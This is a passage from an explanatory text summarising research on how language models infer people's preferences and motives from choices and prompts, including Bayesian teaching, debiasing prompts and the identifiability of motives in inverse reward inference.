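A language model can also try to learn a person's preferences from choices alone, without a program to do the arithmetic. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this by having models recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model saw three flights, recommended one, and then learned which one the user had chosen. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The 624 simulated users covered every combination of weights of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 on these features, except all zeros. After every round, the model made recommendations for 100 new sets of flights without feedback.

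They compared the models with the Bayesian Assistant, a program that starts with equal probabilities for all 624 users and applies Bayes' rule after each choice. Its recommendations matched the user's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Random guessing would match 33% of the time.

Most language models scored little better than guessing and barely improved. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B both stayed at 37%. GPT-4.1 mini went from 40% to 42%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45% to 51%. Llama 3.3 70B improved the most, from 45% to 58%, but its final score only matched the program's score after one round. People who did the same task for 48 of the users improved from 39% to 47%. For Gemma 2 9B, Qiu and colleagues also tried 30 rounds, written reasoning, and numbers in place of descriptions, but none made a meaningful difference.

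The models fail partly because they use information about the user's preferences poorly. When Qiu and colleagues gave Gemma the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of what the user wanted, its recommendations were still right only 38% of the time. When they instead had a program choose flights using the models' own 1-to-5 ratings of the user's preferences, accuracy rose from 37% to 48% for Gemma and from 51% to 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. As with the medical predictions that Capstick and colleagues studied, the models' ratings contained information that their recommendations did not use. But Gemma also updated its ratings poorly, since they led to 43% accuracy after 30 rounds, slightly worse than after five.

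### Training a model to update

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models, training them further on example conversations. In one version of the examples, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, which they call Bayesian teaching, it gave the Bayesian Assistant's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The examples covered every simulated user ten times, for 6,240 conversations in total.

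The table shows accuracy after five rounds on the flight task and on two tasks that were not in the training examples. The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, and the shopping task uses descriptions of real products.

| Task | Model | Original | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights | Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
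| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels | Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Shopping | Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

Training on Bayesian guesses, some of them wrong, works better than training on correct answers because the guesses follow from the evidence so far, which gives the model a rule it can learn. In the first round, nothing in the conversation supports the correct answer, so a model trained on it practises guessing. To check whether the mistakes themselves caused the improvement, Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma on answers that were correct except for random errors in 40% of them, and it reached only 45% accuracy.

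The transfer to shopping matters most for practical use, because nobody can easily list every preference a shopper might have. Models trained directly on shopping conversations reached 81% to 84%, so transfer gave only part of the improvement that direct training did. Qiu and colleagues did not fine-tune larger models or models trained to reason before answering, and the models they tested are now well behind the strongest models.

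### Decision makers whom GPT-5 failed to learn

Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, tested more recent models on a simulated investor who divides a budget between two assets. Only one asset will pay out, with a 50% chance for each, and their prices change each round. An investor who cares only about the average return puts everything into the cheaper asset, while a cautious one buys some of both.

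Two numbers describe each investor. Risk aversion, ρ, sets how quickly extra money loses its value. Disappointment aversion, written here as d, sets how much weight the worse outcome gets:

U = u(better outcome) / (2 + d) + u(worse outcome) · (1 + d) / (2 + d)

At d = 0 both outcomes count equally. At d = 0.9 the worse outcome gets 66% of the weight, and at d = −0.9 it gets only 9%, so the investor cares mostly about the better outcome. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5, Gemini and Claude records of 0, 1, 5, 25 or 125 past choices, then asked them to recommend purchases in 25 new problems. The investors' choices followed the formula without error, but the models were not shown it. The researchers then estimated the values of ρ and d implied by each model's recommendations.

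For a typical investor, with risk aversion ρ = 0.45 and disappointment aversion d = 0.1, GPT-5's recommendations came within 5% of the best purchases after five choices, and 120 more choices did not improve them. As the record grew, its implied ρ moved towards the true value, but its implied d stayed at about zero. An error of 0.1 in d makes little difference to this investor, but going from 5 to 125 choices also generally did not reduce GPT-5's error in d for other types, except the most disappointment-averse. For investors with low risk aversion (ρ = 0.2), more choices often did not improve its estimate of ρ either.

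Some of the failures look like imitation. When ρ was 0.2 and GPT-5 had seen a single choice, it recommended putting nearly the whole budget into the more expensive asset across a wide range of prices. No sensible investor would do this, because both assets are equally likely to pay. After seeing 25 or more choices by a disappointment-averse investor, it settled on an even split at prices where the investor would have favoured the cheaper asset.

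Other models did better than GPT-5. Gemini learned mainly about investors with high disappointment aversion, while Claude learned both numbers for most types. Three standard machine-learning methods with no knowledge of language, including one that copies the most similar past choices, also improved steadily with more data and broadly recovered both numbers. The choices therefore contained the information that GPT-5 failed to learn.

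### How many choices it takes to move a wrong starting belief

With an explicit update, the odds determine how many choices it takes to correct a wrong prior. If the prior gives 95% probability to the wrong preference, the odds against the right one are 19 to 1. When each choice favours the right preference by 3 to 1, three choices are enough to make it the more likely one. At 1.5 to 1, it takes eight. In practice, some choices reveal more than others, and some will favour the wrong preference.

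QuickLAP, by contrast, starts each update from the latest estimate without carrying forward how certain that estimate was, so a wrong weight is as easy to move after 20 corrections as after one. In the invented example, a single confident misreading could push the cone weight 1.86 too high, and it would take four silent corrections of 0.5 each to bring it back. The designers control how quickly weights move by setting the width of the prior.

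No such calculation is possible for implicit updating, because the model's starting belief and choice model are not written down. Its speed has to be measured in experiments. None of these four studies tested either method by giving a system a deliberately wrong belief about a person and counting the choices needed to overturn it.

The flight experiments offer indirect evidence. Qiu and colleagues measured how far each user's weights were from Gemma's stated prior, with most distances between 0 and 2. After five choices, the original Gemma's recommendations were about 10 points less accurate for each unit of distance. After Bayesian teaching, Gemma's accuracy did not fall with distance. In one example with a user far from Gemma's prior, the Bayesian Assistant identified the right preferences within a few rounds, while the original Gemma still gave high probability to preferences that the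 user's choices had contradicted. The Bayesian Assistant had an easier start because it began with equal probabilities and had no wrong belief to overcome.

Qiu and colleagues also gave the Bayesian Assistant a prior copied from Gemma, or its opposite, before using it to produce training examples. After training on these examples, Gemma reached 71% when the assistant had the copied prior and 66% when it had the opposite one, compared with 76% when the assistant began with equal probabilities. These figures measure how well Gemma learned from the assistant, but not how quickly the assistant itself recovered from a skewed prior.

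The GPT-5 results come closest to showing how many choices it takes to correct a model's initial assumptions. Without any past choices, GPT-5 recommended whatever maximised the average return, as if ρ and d were both zero. This was wrong for every investor in the study, since their risk aversion, ρ, was at least 0.2. For the typical investor, five choices were enough to correct most of the resulting error, but even 125 did not change GPT-5's assumption about disappointment.

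A wrong belief is also easy to overlook when most people fit it. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their flight preferences and then choose flights. The original models predicted these choices well from the start and did not improve as they saw more, mainly because they already assumed that travellers want cheap flights, and most do. A traveller who wanted an expensive flight at an odd hour would have received the same recommendations as everyone else.

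## Prompts that ask for situational explanations

The methods described so far need a list of motives or features, a choice model and at least one observed choice, while changing the prompt takes only some extra wording. Researchers have tried four main kinds of prompt. The table applies each one to the man who ordered the cheapest dish at the work lunch.

| Kind of prompt | Example | What reaches the model |
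|---|---|---|
| Direct request | "Weigh his circumstances before you explain his order." | No new facts |
| Perspective-taking | "Which of these events does he know about?", then the question with only those events | Fewer facts, because the prompt drops what he doesn't know |
| Description first | "What is his goal?" or "Summarise the situation", with the reply added to the next prompt | The model's own text, based on the same description |
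| Removing bias | "Remove bias from your answer by answering again." | A hint that the first answer was biased, whether or not it was |

None of these prompts can supply a fact that the description omits, such as that the kitchen had run out of everything else. But a better prompt may correct errors that occur when a model has a relevant fact and fails to use it. In the food court task, for example, GPT-4o was told that the Japanese restaurant was closed, but its answers to a plain question barely reflected this.

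### Asking the model to remove its bias

In *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, could correct its own stereotypes. They used 15,556 questions about nine kinds of social group, such as age, religion and nationality. In one question, a tutor has an African American student and a Caucasian student. One wants an A and the other just wants to pass, and the model has to choose which one wants the A. The text doesn't indicate which, so the correct answer is that it can't be determined, but GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the Caucasian student.

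In one method, the model explained which answers relied on invalid assumptions before answering. In the other, it answered and was then told, "Remove bias from your answer by answering the question again with a single letter." The researchers scored bias from −1, when every answer contradicts the stereotype, to 1, when every answer follows it. The score fell from 0.136 to 0.045 with the explanation and to 0.023 with the instruction to answer again. That instruction changed 19.5% of the answers from wrong to right and 4.5% from right to wrong.

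Gallegos and colleagues used only questions whose correct answer is "can't be determined", so a model that gave this reply every time would have scored perfectly. The result could therefore mean either that the model relies less on stereotypes or that it has become more cautious. The benchmark also contains questions whose text does reveal the answer, and too much caution would have lowered the score on those. A model may also correct the answer it is asked about but keep the same tendency elsewhere, which would take separate tests to detect.

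### Writing down the goal or the context first

Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit (2026), in *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics*, compared this instruction, which they call Self-Debias, with their own method on tweets posted during natural disasters. In intent detection, the model usually had to decide whether the writer was seeking or offering help. In theme detection, it had to decide whether a tweet was about donations and volunteering, infrastructure, or affected people. They tested Llama3 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral and Gemma with 7 billion each, all far smaller than the strongest models of 2026.

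Salemi and colleagues reasoned that intent depends mainly on what the writer wants, which is a dispositional cause, and that theme depends mainly on events, which are situational. Their method gives the model a different aid for each task:

1. The model reads the tweet and writes an aid, which is the writer's goal for intent detection or a summary of the tweet for theme detection.
2. A second prompt contains the tweet, the definitions of the categories and the aid, and asks the model to think step by step about the goal or the summary.
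3. The model chooses a category.

The baseline was the same prompt without the aid, ending in "Let's think step by step." One tweet addressed anyone whose horses needed shelter from the Lilac wildfire and gave a link. With the baseline prompt, Llama3 classified this tweet as a request for help. When it first wrote down the writer's goal, it concluded that the writer wanted to connect horse owners with a shelter and correctly classified the tweet as an offer.

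The table shows Llama3's macro-F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100. For each category, F1 combines the share of its members that the model finds with the share of the model's choices for that category that are right. Each category counts equally, however common it is.

| Task and tweets | Baseline | Self-Debias | With the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent: Lilac wildfire, English | 80.8 | 79.6 | 88.7 |
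| Intent: Thomas wildfire, English | 82.5 | 82.4 | 86.2 |
| Intent: Haiti earthquake, Haitian Creole | 67.2 | 64.1 | 69.8 |
| Intent: Chile earthquake, Spanish | 70.0 | 72.1 | 70.9 |
| Theme: Alberta flood, English | 74.0 | 75.7 | 79.3 |
| Theme: Colorado flood, English | 79.4 | 79.5 | 83.2 |
| Theme: Chile earthquake, Spanish | 67.3 | 65.6 | 72.3 |
| Theme: Italy earthquake, Italian | 77.4 | 70.3 | 81.2 |

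The aid improved on the baseline for all three models on the English tweets. Mistral's score rose from 77.6 to 81.8 on the Lilac tweets and from 79.4 to 87.4 on the Thomas tweets. The gains in theme detection were smaller, at 1.2 and 1.8 points for Mistral and 1.5 and 1.6 points for Gemma. Self-Debias matched the aid in only one English case, with both scoring 84.2 for Gemma on the Colorado flood. For Mistral, Self-Debias did worse than the baseline on all four English tweet sets. One possible reason is that GPT-3.5 Turbo could become more cautious by answering "can't be determined", an option these tasks didn't offer.

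The results in other languages were mixed. The aid had the best score in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Self-Debias was slightly ahead for Llama3 and Mistral in detecting intent in the Spanish tweets. For Gemma, it led by 78.6 to 72.0 in detecting themes in Spanish and by 74.5 to 72.6 in Italian. But the aid's largest gain was on the Haitian Creole tweets, where Gemma's score rose from 51.7 to 65.4. Salemi and colleagues caution that an aid written in English may not preserve everything the original message implied.

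The aids contained little beyond what was already in the tweets. Human evaluators checked 180 of them for each task and judged 98% to be faithful to the tweet. Even the "context" aid only gave a summary and added no outside facts about the flood or earthquake. The improvement must therefore have come from better use of the tweet and of what the models had learned in training. The improvement also depended on which model wrote the aid. On the Lilac tweets, Llama3 scored 88.7 with its own aids and 84.5 with another model's, while Gemma rose from 83.8 to 86.0 when it used another model's aids.

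### The direction of the error

Salemi and colleagues define social-attribution bias as relying unevenly on dispositional and situational causes, so a model can be biased toward either kind. To find the direction of the bias, they described intent detection to each model and asked which kind of cause mattered more for the task. They used 10 versions of the question and collected 200 answers per model. All three models underrated dispositional causes.

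A standard instruction to give more weight to circumstances would therefore have pushed these models the wrong way. A wildfire is a good reason to expect a request for help, but the tweet about horses makes sense as an offer only if the reader considers what the writer wanted. This fits Raj and colleagues' finding that smaller Llama models leaned more towards external causes than the largest did. The two studies measured different things, but together they suggest that the right correction depends on the model as well as the task.

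The evidence that the aids reduced this bias is indirect. The models' answers about which causes matter for a task may not match how they classify tweets. Salemi and colleagues inferred the reduction from higher classification scores, which mean that a model's classifications matched annotators' labels more often. Nobody asked the people who wrote the tweets what they had wanted. In the English intent data, for example, a tweet counted as an offer of help if annotators had labelled it as announcing an available service.

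Agreement could have risen for other reasons. Writing an aid gives the model an extra pass over a short, ambiguous text, which might help even if its explanations were not biased. Salemi and colleagues report results with the goal aid only for intent detection and with the summary only for theme detection. Swapping the two would have tested whether matching the type of cause to the task mattered.

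### Taking the person's perspective

People often misread an action because they know something the actor does not. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a prompt designed for this problem. In its example, a woman fills a customer's cup with whole milk, and a man replaces it with oat milk while she isn't looking. When asked which drink she thinks the customer received, a model often names the oat milk because the story mentions it.

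Their method uses two prompts. The first asks which events the woman knows about. The second asks the question and includes only those events, so it leaves out the switch. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 67% to 81% on one set of false-belief questions and from 41% to 70.5% on another. GPT-4 improved from 25.5% to 87.75% on the first set, but only from 89% to 92% on the second, where ordinary chain-of-thought prompting reached 93%.

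Hiding the information matters more than asking for the person's point of view. When Wilf and colleagues combined both steps in one prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores fell to 59% and 51%, because the prompt still contained the whole story. It scored 96% on both sets when people wrote the filtered stories. The models could reason from the right facts but were worse at selecting them.

These tests had fixed answers about beliefs, so they do not directly measure how well a model infers motives. But the prompting method could improve a choice model. LAIP, which was used in the food court task, did poorly when the person had a false belief, and its likelihoods might improve if the language model saw only what the person knew.

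Cases are harder when the description leaves things out, because the model then has to guess. Wilf and colleagues looked at 30 questions from a real-world dataset, including one about why a romantic interest had not replied to a message. GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly suggested that the person might have been busy with schoolwork, based on a passing mention of studying. In other cases it misread the situation, and once it based a detailed perspective on a premise that was not in the question. An invented circumstance can make a false explanation seem considerate.

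Adopting a perspective can also introduce new errors. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged whether an argument would change someone's mind, either as if they were that person or as outside observers. When judging as that person, all eight missed fewer real changes of mind but predicted more that did not happen. *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that giving a model a social identity can introduce or amplify stereotypes.

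Some changes of perspective have almost no effect. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) had five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. The models rated the doctor's motives on a six-point scale. In one version the events happened recently in the rater's own team, and in the other the rater heard about them later. The prompts also gave the models ages, genders and student status to match two groups of human participants.

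The models' ratings of the doctor's sense of duty differed by less than 0.1 points between the two versions, while the human groups' ratings differed by 0.34. The human difference may have had other causes, because the groups also differed in age and in how they were recruited. The prompts also did not remove other differences between the models' ratings and people's. On average, the models rated the doctor's wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did and his wish to harm the colleague 1.07 points lower. Duty, kindness and malice are all dispositional explanations, so an instruction to consider the situation would not indicate which of them the model should favor.

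### Prompts that shift one judgement and leave another

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined how prompts affect the weight models give to different facts. They collected 206 stories from 24 papers in cognitive science, along with 25 human answers to each. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy climbs on without permission, and the horse breaks. People tend to answer that Billy caused the damage, although it took the weight of both children.

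The researchers measured the influence of a feature, such as an abnormal event, by comparing how often people or models answered "yes" about stories with and without it. Changing the prompting method shifted how strongly models treated abnormal events as causes and how their moral judgements depended on whether an action benefited the actor or other people. It had little effect on the weight they gave to whether a harm was inevitable.

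Describing the model as a particular person had similarly uneven effects. Across descriptions, agreement with people ranged from 18.5% to 37.1% for moral judgements, but only from 37.2% to 42.7% for judgements about causes. An automated search found that the prompt "James is a consequentialist" raised agreement on moral questions by 8.1 points for one GPT-3.5 model, but it found no prompt that improved another GPT-3.5 model's judgements about causes.

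These models are old, and the questions were about blame and permission rather than motives, but the practical lesson probably still applies. A prompt that improves a model's judgements about lateness at work may not improve its judgements about cheap lunches.

### Asking for both kinds of explanation

Another approach is to have the model argue for an internal and an external cause and then choose between them. The closest recent test is *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which covers failures by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Psychologists have found that people tend to blame circumstances for their own failures and character for other people's. Li and colleagues gave models 200 records of ambiguous failures, once in the role of the agent that had failed and once in the role of an outside reviewer.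 For most models, changing the role changed the verdict in more than 20% of cases. GPT-5.1's verdict changed in 6% of failures involving a human user and 26% of those involving two agents.

They then used tasks in which the cause of a failure was known. An agent answered questions about financial reports using documents that another program had retrieved. A failure had an external cause if a necessary document was missing, and an internal cause if the documents were sufficient but the answer was wrong.

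A small model, Qwen3 4B, identified the cause correctly in 51.2% of cases. Prompting it to take the roles of a defensive agent and a critical reviewer did not help (50.0%). A structured prompt that asked it to state its first explanation, check that explanation against the documents and then settle on a cause reached 57.6%. Training the model on this procedure raised accuracy to 71.2%. On a second task, about database queries, the same four approaches scored 33.0%, 35.4%, 45.8% and 61.4%, respectively.

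The structured prompt directed the model to evidence it already had, and the training also provided thousands of cases with known causes. A description of the man's lunch usually includes neither such evidence nor a known cause, because it doesn't establish whether he was careful with money.

Li and colleagues also warn about two simpler instructions. They write that telling an agent to "be objective" typically produces defensive justifications, and that forcing it to take the opposing view can lead to groundless self-blame. They report no figures for the "be objective" prompt in their main experiments. Such prompts are easy to add to any question about a person's motives, but few studies have directly tested whether they make the answers more accurate.

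### How far the answer should move

A prompt about circumstances can also make a model overcorrect. In the lunch example, an observer who never thinks of a spending limit ends up 80% sure that the man is thrifty. Suppose that 30% of employers set a limit that leaves only the cheapest dish. A thrifty diner would then order that dish 86% of the time and a diner who ignores price would order it 44% of the time, so an observer who accounts for the limit would be 66% sure that the man is thrifty. If the prompt leads a model to treat a limit as 90% likely, the probability falls to 52%, and the order becomes almost no evidence of whether he is thrifty.

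The correct figure depends on how common spending limits are, information the prompt does not include. The prompt changes the model's starting assumptions without adding evidence about this lunch.

Overcorrection may be a particular risk for language models. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) tested cases where an effect has two possible causes and the observer learns that one of them is present. This should make the other cause less likely, just as learning about a spending limit makes thrift a less likely explanation for someone's choice. Most of the models lowered the other cause's probability a lot, while people lowered it only a little. A large reduction can be correct when the first cause is known to be present, but a model that makes the same reduction for a circumstance it has only imagined will excuse too much.

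Adding a relevant fact to the story has a much clearer effect. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave Google's Gemma 4 12B a story about Stephan, an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers and either reports them or keeps quiet. The model completed a sentence about what Stephan wanted. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of human participants had named a hostile motive, such as getting back at the colleagues, while the model named one in 0 to 1% of its completions. When the researchers added a sentence that gave Stephan a grudge, the model named a hostile motive in 55% to 93% of completions. When they instead added a sentence of similar length about Stephan moving an armchair, it did so in 0 to 7%.

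The added sentence therefore worked because of its content. Without it, the model almost never considered a motive that some people considered. In a related test, four newer Claude models, including Opus 5.5, also rated a whistleblower's motives more kindly than people did. Wu and Shi did not ask people about the version with the grudge, so their study does not show whether the model responded to it too strongly.

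## When choice data can remove a bias in the prior

Watching a person's later choices can add facts about her that rewording a prompt cannot. Suppose a woman takes the cheap, slow bus to work, although a faster, more expensive one leaves from the same stop. A language model reads a short description of her and gives a probability of 0.8 that she is stingy (a dispositional explanation) and 0.2 that she is short of money this month (a situational one). If 0.8 is too high, her later trips can correct it only when the two motives would lead her to take different buses.

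### The same bus before and after payday

Before payday, a stingy person and a person short of money would both take the cheap bus with probability 0.9. Each cheap trip therefore multiplies the probability of each explanation by 0.9 in Bayes' rule, and rescaling them to add up to one returns them to 0.8 and 0.2. Even a hundred cheap trips would not change these probabilities, and neither would an occasional more expensive trip, since both kinds of person would take one with probability 0.1.

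After payday, a stingy person would still take the dearer bus with probability 0.1, but someone who had been short of money would take it with probability 0.8. One dearer trip then gives

P(stingy | dearer bus) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.33

and a second lowers the probability to 0.06. A cheap trip after payday is evidence for stinginess and raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.95.

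The table compares this prior with a prior of 0.5, which the model might give if the prompt told it to consider her circumstances.

| What the observer has seen | Stingy, starting from 0.8 | Stingy, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Any number of trips before payday | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| One dearer trip after payday | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Two dearer trips after payday | 0.06 | 0.02 |
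| One cheap trip after payday | 0.95 | 0.82 |

After she chooses a pricier trip twice, both priors lead to nearly the same answer, so the prompt hardly matters. Before payday, the difference between the answers comes entirely from the prompt, which contains no evidence about her. Changing the prior from 0.8 to 0.5 is an improvement only if fewer than 65% of the cheap-bus commuters who fit her description are stingy, since 65% is the midpoint between the two priors. If the true rate is 30%, the new prior is better, but if it is 75%, the prompt has made the answer worse while making it look more considerate. To find out whether the rate is above or below 65%, an observer would need other information, such as what similar commuters did after they were paid.

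### What happens to quantities the choices do not depend on

A quantity is identified if enough data of the given kind would pin it down. To see what happens to one that is not, divide what the observer doesn't know into two parts, φ and ψ. Suppose the data depend on them only through φ, so that p(data | φ, ψ) = p(data | φ). Bayes' rule then gives

p(ψ | φ, data) = p(data | φ, ψ) · p(ψ | φ) / p(data | φ) = p(ψ | φ)

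The two likelihoods cancel, so once φ is known, the data do not change the probabilities of ψ. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, trace this definition of a nonidentifiable quantity to a 1979 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid. In the bus example, φ is how often she takes the cheap bus before payday and ψ is her motive. Both motives give the same φ, so her choices leave the prior of 0.8 unchanged.

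Bayes' rule still produces an answer in such cases, with no sign of a problem in the arithmetic. In *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (1998), the economist Dale Poirier showed that the analysis is always possible if the prior is a proper probability distribution, but that for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior.

The probability of a motive can still change if the prior links the motive to something that choices do reveal. Suppose some commuters are regular, taking the cheap bus on 90% of days before payday, and others are changeable, taking it on 50%. Under the language model's prior, 90% of stingy people and 60% of people short of money are regular. If her trips show that she is regular, the probability that she is stingy rises from 0.80 to 0.86. If they show that she is changeable, it falls to 0.50. Observing more trips cannot move the probability beyond these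 values, because the trips establish only her habits. The step from habits to motive depends entirely on the model's assumption about which people are regular, so any bias in that assumption will also bias the final probability.

Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, describe the same indirect learning in statistical models. They add that in models with a fixed, finite number of parameters, a prior can make an unidentified quantity identified only by leaving no doubt about it, which makes the identification completely artificial. For example, if the prior assumes that every regular commuter is stingy, enough cheap trips would seem to prove that she is stingy, when the prior had already assumed it. They also cite Joseph Kadane's 1974 observation that identification is a property of the likelihood. A new prompt for the prior therefore can't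 make trips before payday informative about her motive. The observer needs a different kind of trip, or further knowledge that changes the probability of a trip under each motive.

### Opposite tastes with opposite skill

Some pairs of explanations cannot be distinguished by any choice data. Under the Boltzmann rule, a person's choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the utility u(j) of each option j. Replacing β with −β and u with −u leaves every product unchanged, so the probabilities stay the same in every situation and for every set of options.

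Suppose one woman values the cheap bus 2.2 units more than the expensive one and has β = 1. Another values the expensive bus 2.2 units more and has β = −1, so she tends to pick the bus she values less. Both take the cheap bus 90% of the time, but for opposite reasons.

Here φ is the product of β and u, which the choices reveal, and ψ is the sign of β. Suppose an observer thinks that 95% of people choose in line with their aims, and that people are equally likely to prefer either bus. After seeing the woman take the cheap bus enough times, the observer will be 95% sure that she prefers it, and seeing more trips won't change that. Most researchers require β to be positive, which amounts to raising the 95% to 100%. This requirement is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

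### A motive missing from the list

An observer can also become very confident for the wrong reason. Suppose the language model lists only "stingy" and "generous", at equal odds, and a generous person would take the cheap bus with probability 0.1. Three cheap trips before payday give

P(stingy) = (0.5 × 0.9³) / (0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³) = 0.999

The odds are 729 to 1. On a widely used scale that Sosa and colleagues reproduce, odds above 150 to 1 count as very strong evidence, and here they are strong evidence that she is not generous. But if the list had also included "short of money", with a prior of one third for each motive, the same trips would have raised the probability that she is stingy to only 0.5.

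The observer's equal starting odds looked impartial, and every further cheap trip would have made the observer more certain. GPT-4o's list of hypotheses about Alice had a similar gap because it left out her circumstances.

Trips after payday can expose the gap, but it may show up only in the likelihoods and not in the posterior. Suppose she takes the cheap bus three times before payday and the more expensive bus three times after it. Either listed motive gives all six trips a probability of 0.9³ × 0.1³, or about 0.0007, so the posterior returns to 0.5 for each. An observer who looked only at the posterior might conclude that she is stingy on some days and generous on others. But tossing a coin each morning would produce the same trips with probability 0.016, about 21 times higher, and someone short of money would produce them with probability 0.37. When every listed motive predicts the choices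 worse than a coin toss does, the observer has reason to look for another motive.

This check is useless if all the trips fall before payday. Three cheap trips have a probability of 0.73 whether the person is stingy or short of money, so the incomplete list appears to explain them well.

### A wrong choice model

Even if the list includes both motives, the choice model may be wrong about how they lead to choices. Suppose the woman really was short of money, but she had bought a strip of tickets for the cheap bus and is still using them up. After payday she takes the more expensive bus on only 30% of days, while the observer's choice model predicts 80%.

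If the observer wrongly expects someone short of money to take the dearer bus on 80% of days after payday, ten trips, three of them on the dearer bus, raise the probability that she is stingy from 0.8 to 0.997. Starting from 0.5 helps very little, because the same trips then give 0.986. After thirty trips at the same rate, an observer who started at 0.8 would think stinginess more than a million times as likely as a shortage of money. With the correct figure of 30%, that observer would reach 0.46 after ten trips and 0.04 after thirty. Under a wrong model, the posterior settles on whichever motive predicts behaviour closest to what the person does. Her 30% is closer to the 10% expected of a stingy person than to the 80% expected of someone short of money. The evidence would favour a shortage of money only if she took the dearer bus on more than about 42% of days.

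*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People commonly underestimate how long their work will take, but an observer who assumes that the student overvalues immediate pleasures might instead infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. An observer who assumes only random error can't tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the time, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it.

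A simulation in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggests the same. An agent on a grid plans only a few steps ahead, so it moves to a nearby reward without considering a better one farther away. An observer who assumes that the agent follows the Boltzmann rule infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one. Across the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed the inferences far more than the irrationality itself did. Language models tend to expect more rational behaviour than people show, so a choice model taken from one may well contain this sort of error.

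### How much a small error can matter

Researchers disagree about how much a slightly wrong choice model matters. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied an observer who knows a person's behaviour completely and infers a reward function that would produce it under the assumed choice model. They measured the error from 0, when the inferred and true reward functions rank all ways of behaving in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders.

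An incorrect positive value of β does no harm by this measure, because the observer can compensate by rescaling the reward function. In the tea example, overestimating β did make an observer too sure of the wrong preference, but that observer had seen only one or two cups and could not rescale the two listed preferences.

A wrong discount rate is much worse. The discount rate, γ, sets how much less a reward is worth to the person when it arrives one step later. Suppose someone pays a £1,000 deposit on a bicycle and gets back £1,010.10 a month later. If a pound next month is worth 99p to her today, the deposit costs her nothing overall. An observer who assumes 98p calculates a loss of about £10 and infers that she must want the bicycle enough to make up for it. The error in γ is tiny, but the deposit can be as large as one likes. In symbols, the reward functions R and

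R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

lead to the same behaviour for any function Φ of the situation s, with s′ the situation that follows. The additions cancel only at the right γ.

Skalse and Abate used this to prove that if γ is wrong by any amount, no one can guarantee an error below 0.5. The same holds if the observer is slightly wrong about how actions lead to outcomes. They also cite Rachel Freedman and colleagues, who found that a wrong list of available options can be catastrophic in some cases. An observer's list is wrong if, for example, it includes the more expensive bus when that bus has been cancelled.

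These are worst cases. The proof allows reward functions with huge amounts that cancel out, and few people may have motives like that. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding such functions might restore some guarantees, provided the true one isn't excluded. They also show that nearly opposite reward functions can produce nearly identical behaviour. This can happen when a person is almost indifferent between her options, and then a mistake about which one she slightly prefers does her little harm.

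Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They did prove that when a person can choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the choice model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. But their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer happened to see, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under an additional assumption, strong log-concavity, they proved a limit:

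average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the choice model

The error in the choice model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assumed probabilities of actions are from the real ones. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action curves as the reward changes. Roughly, the assumption is that if raising the value of chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never makes them more likely to choose vanilla again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this assumption.

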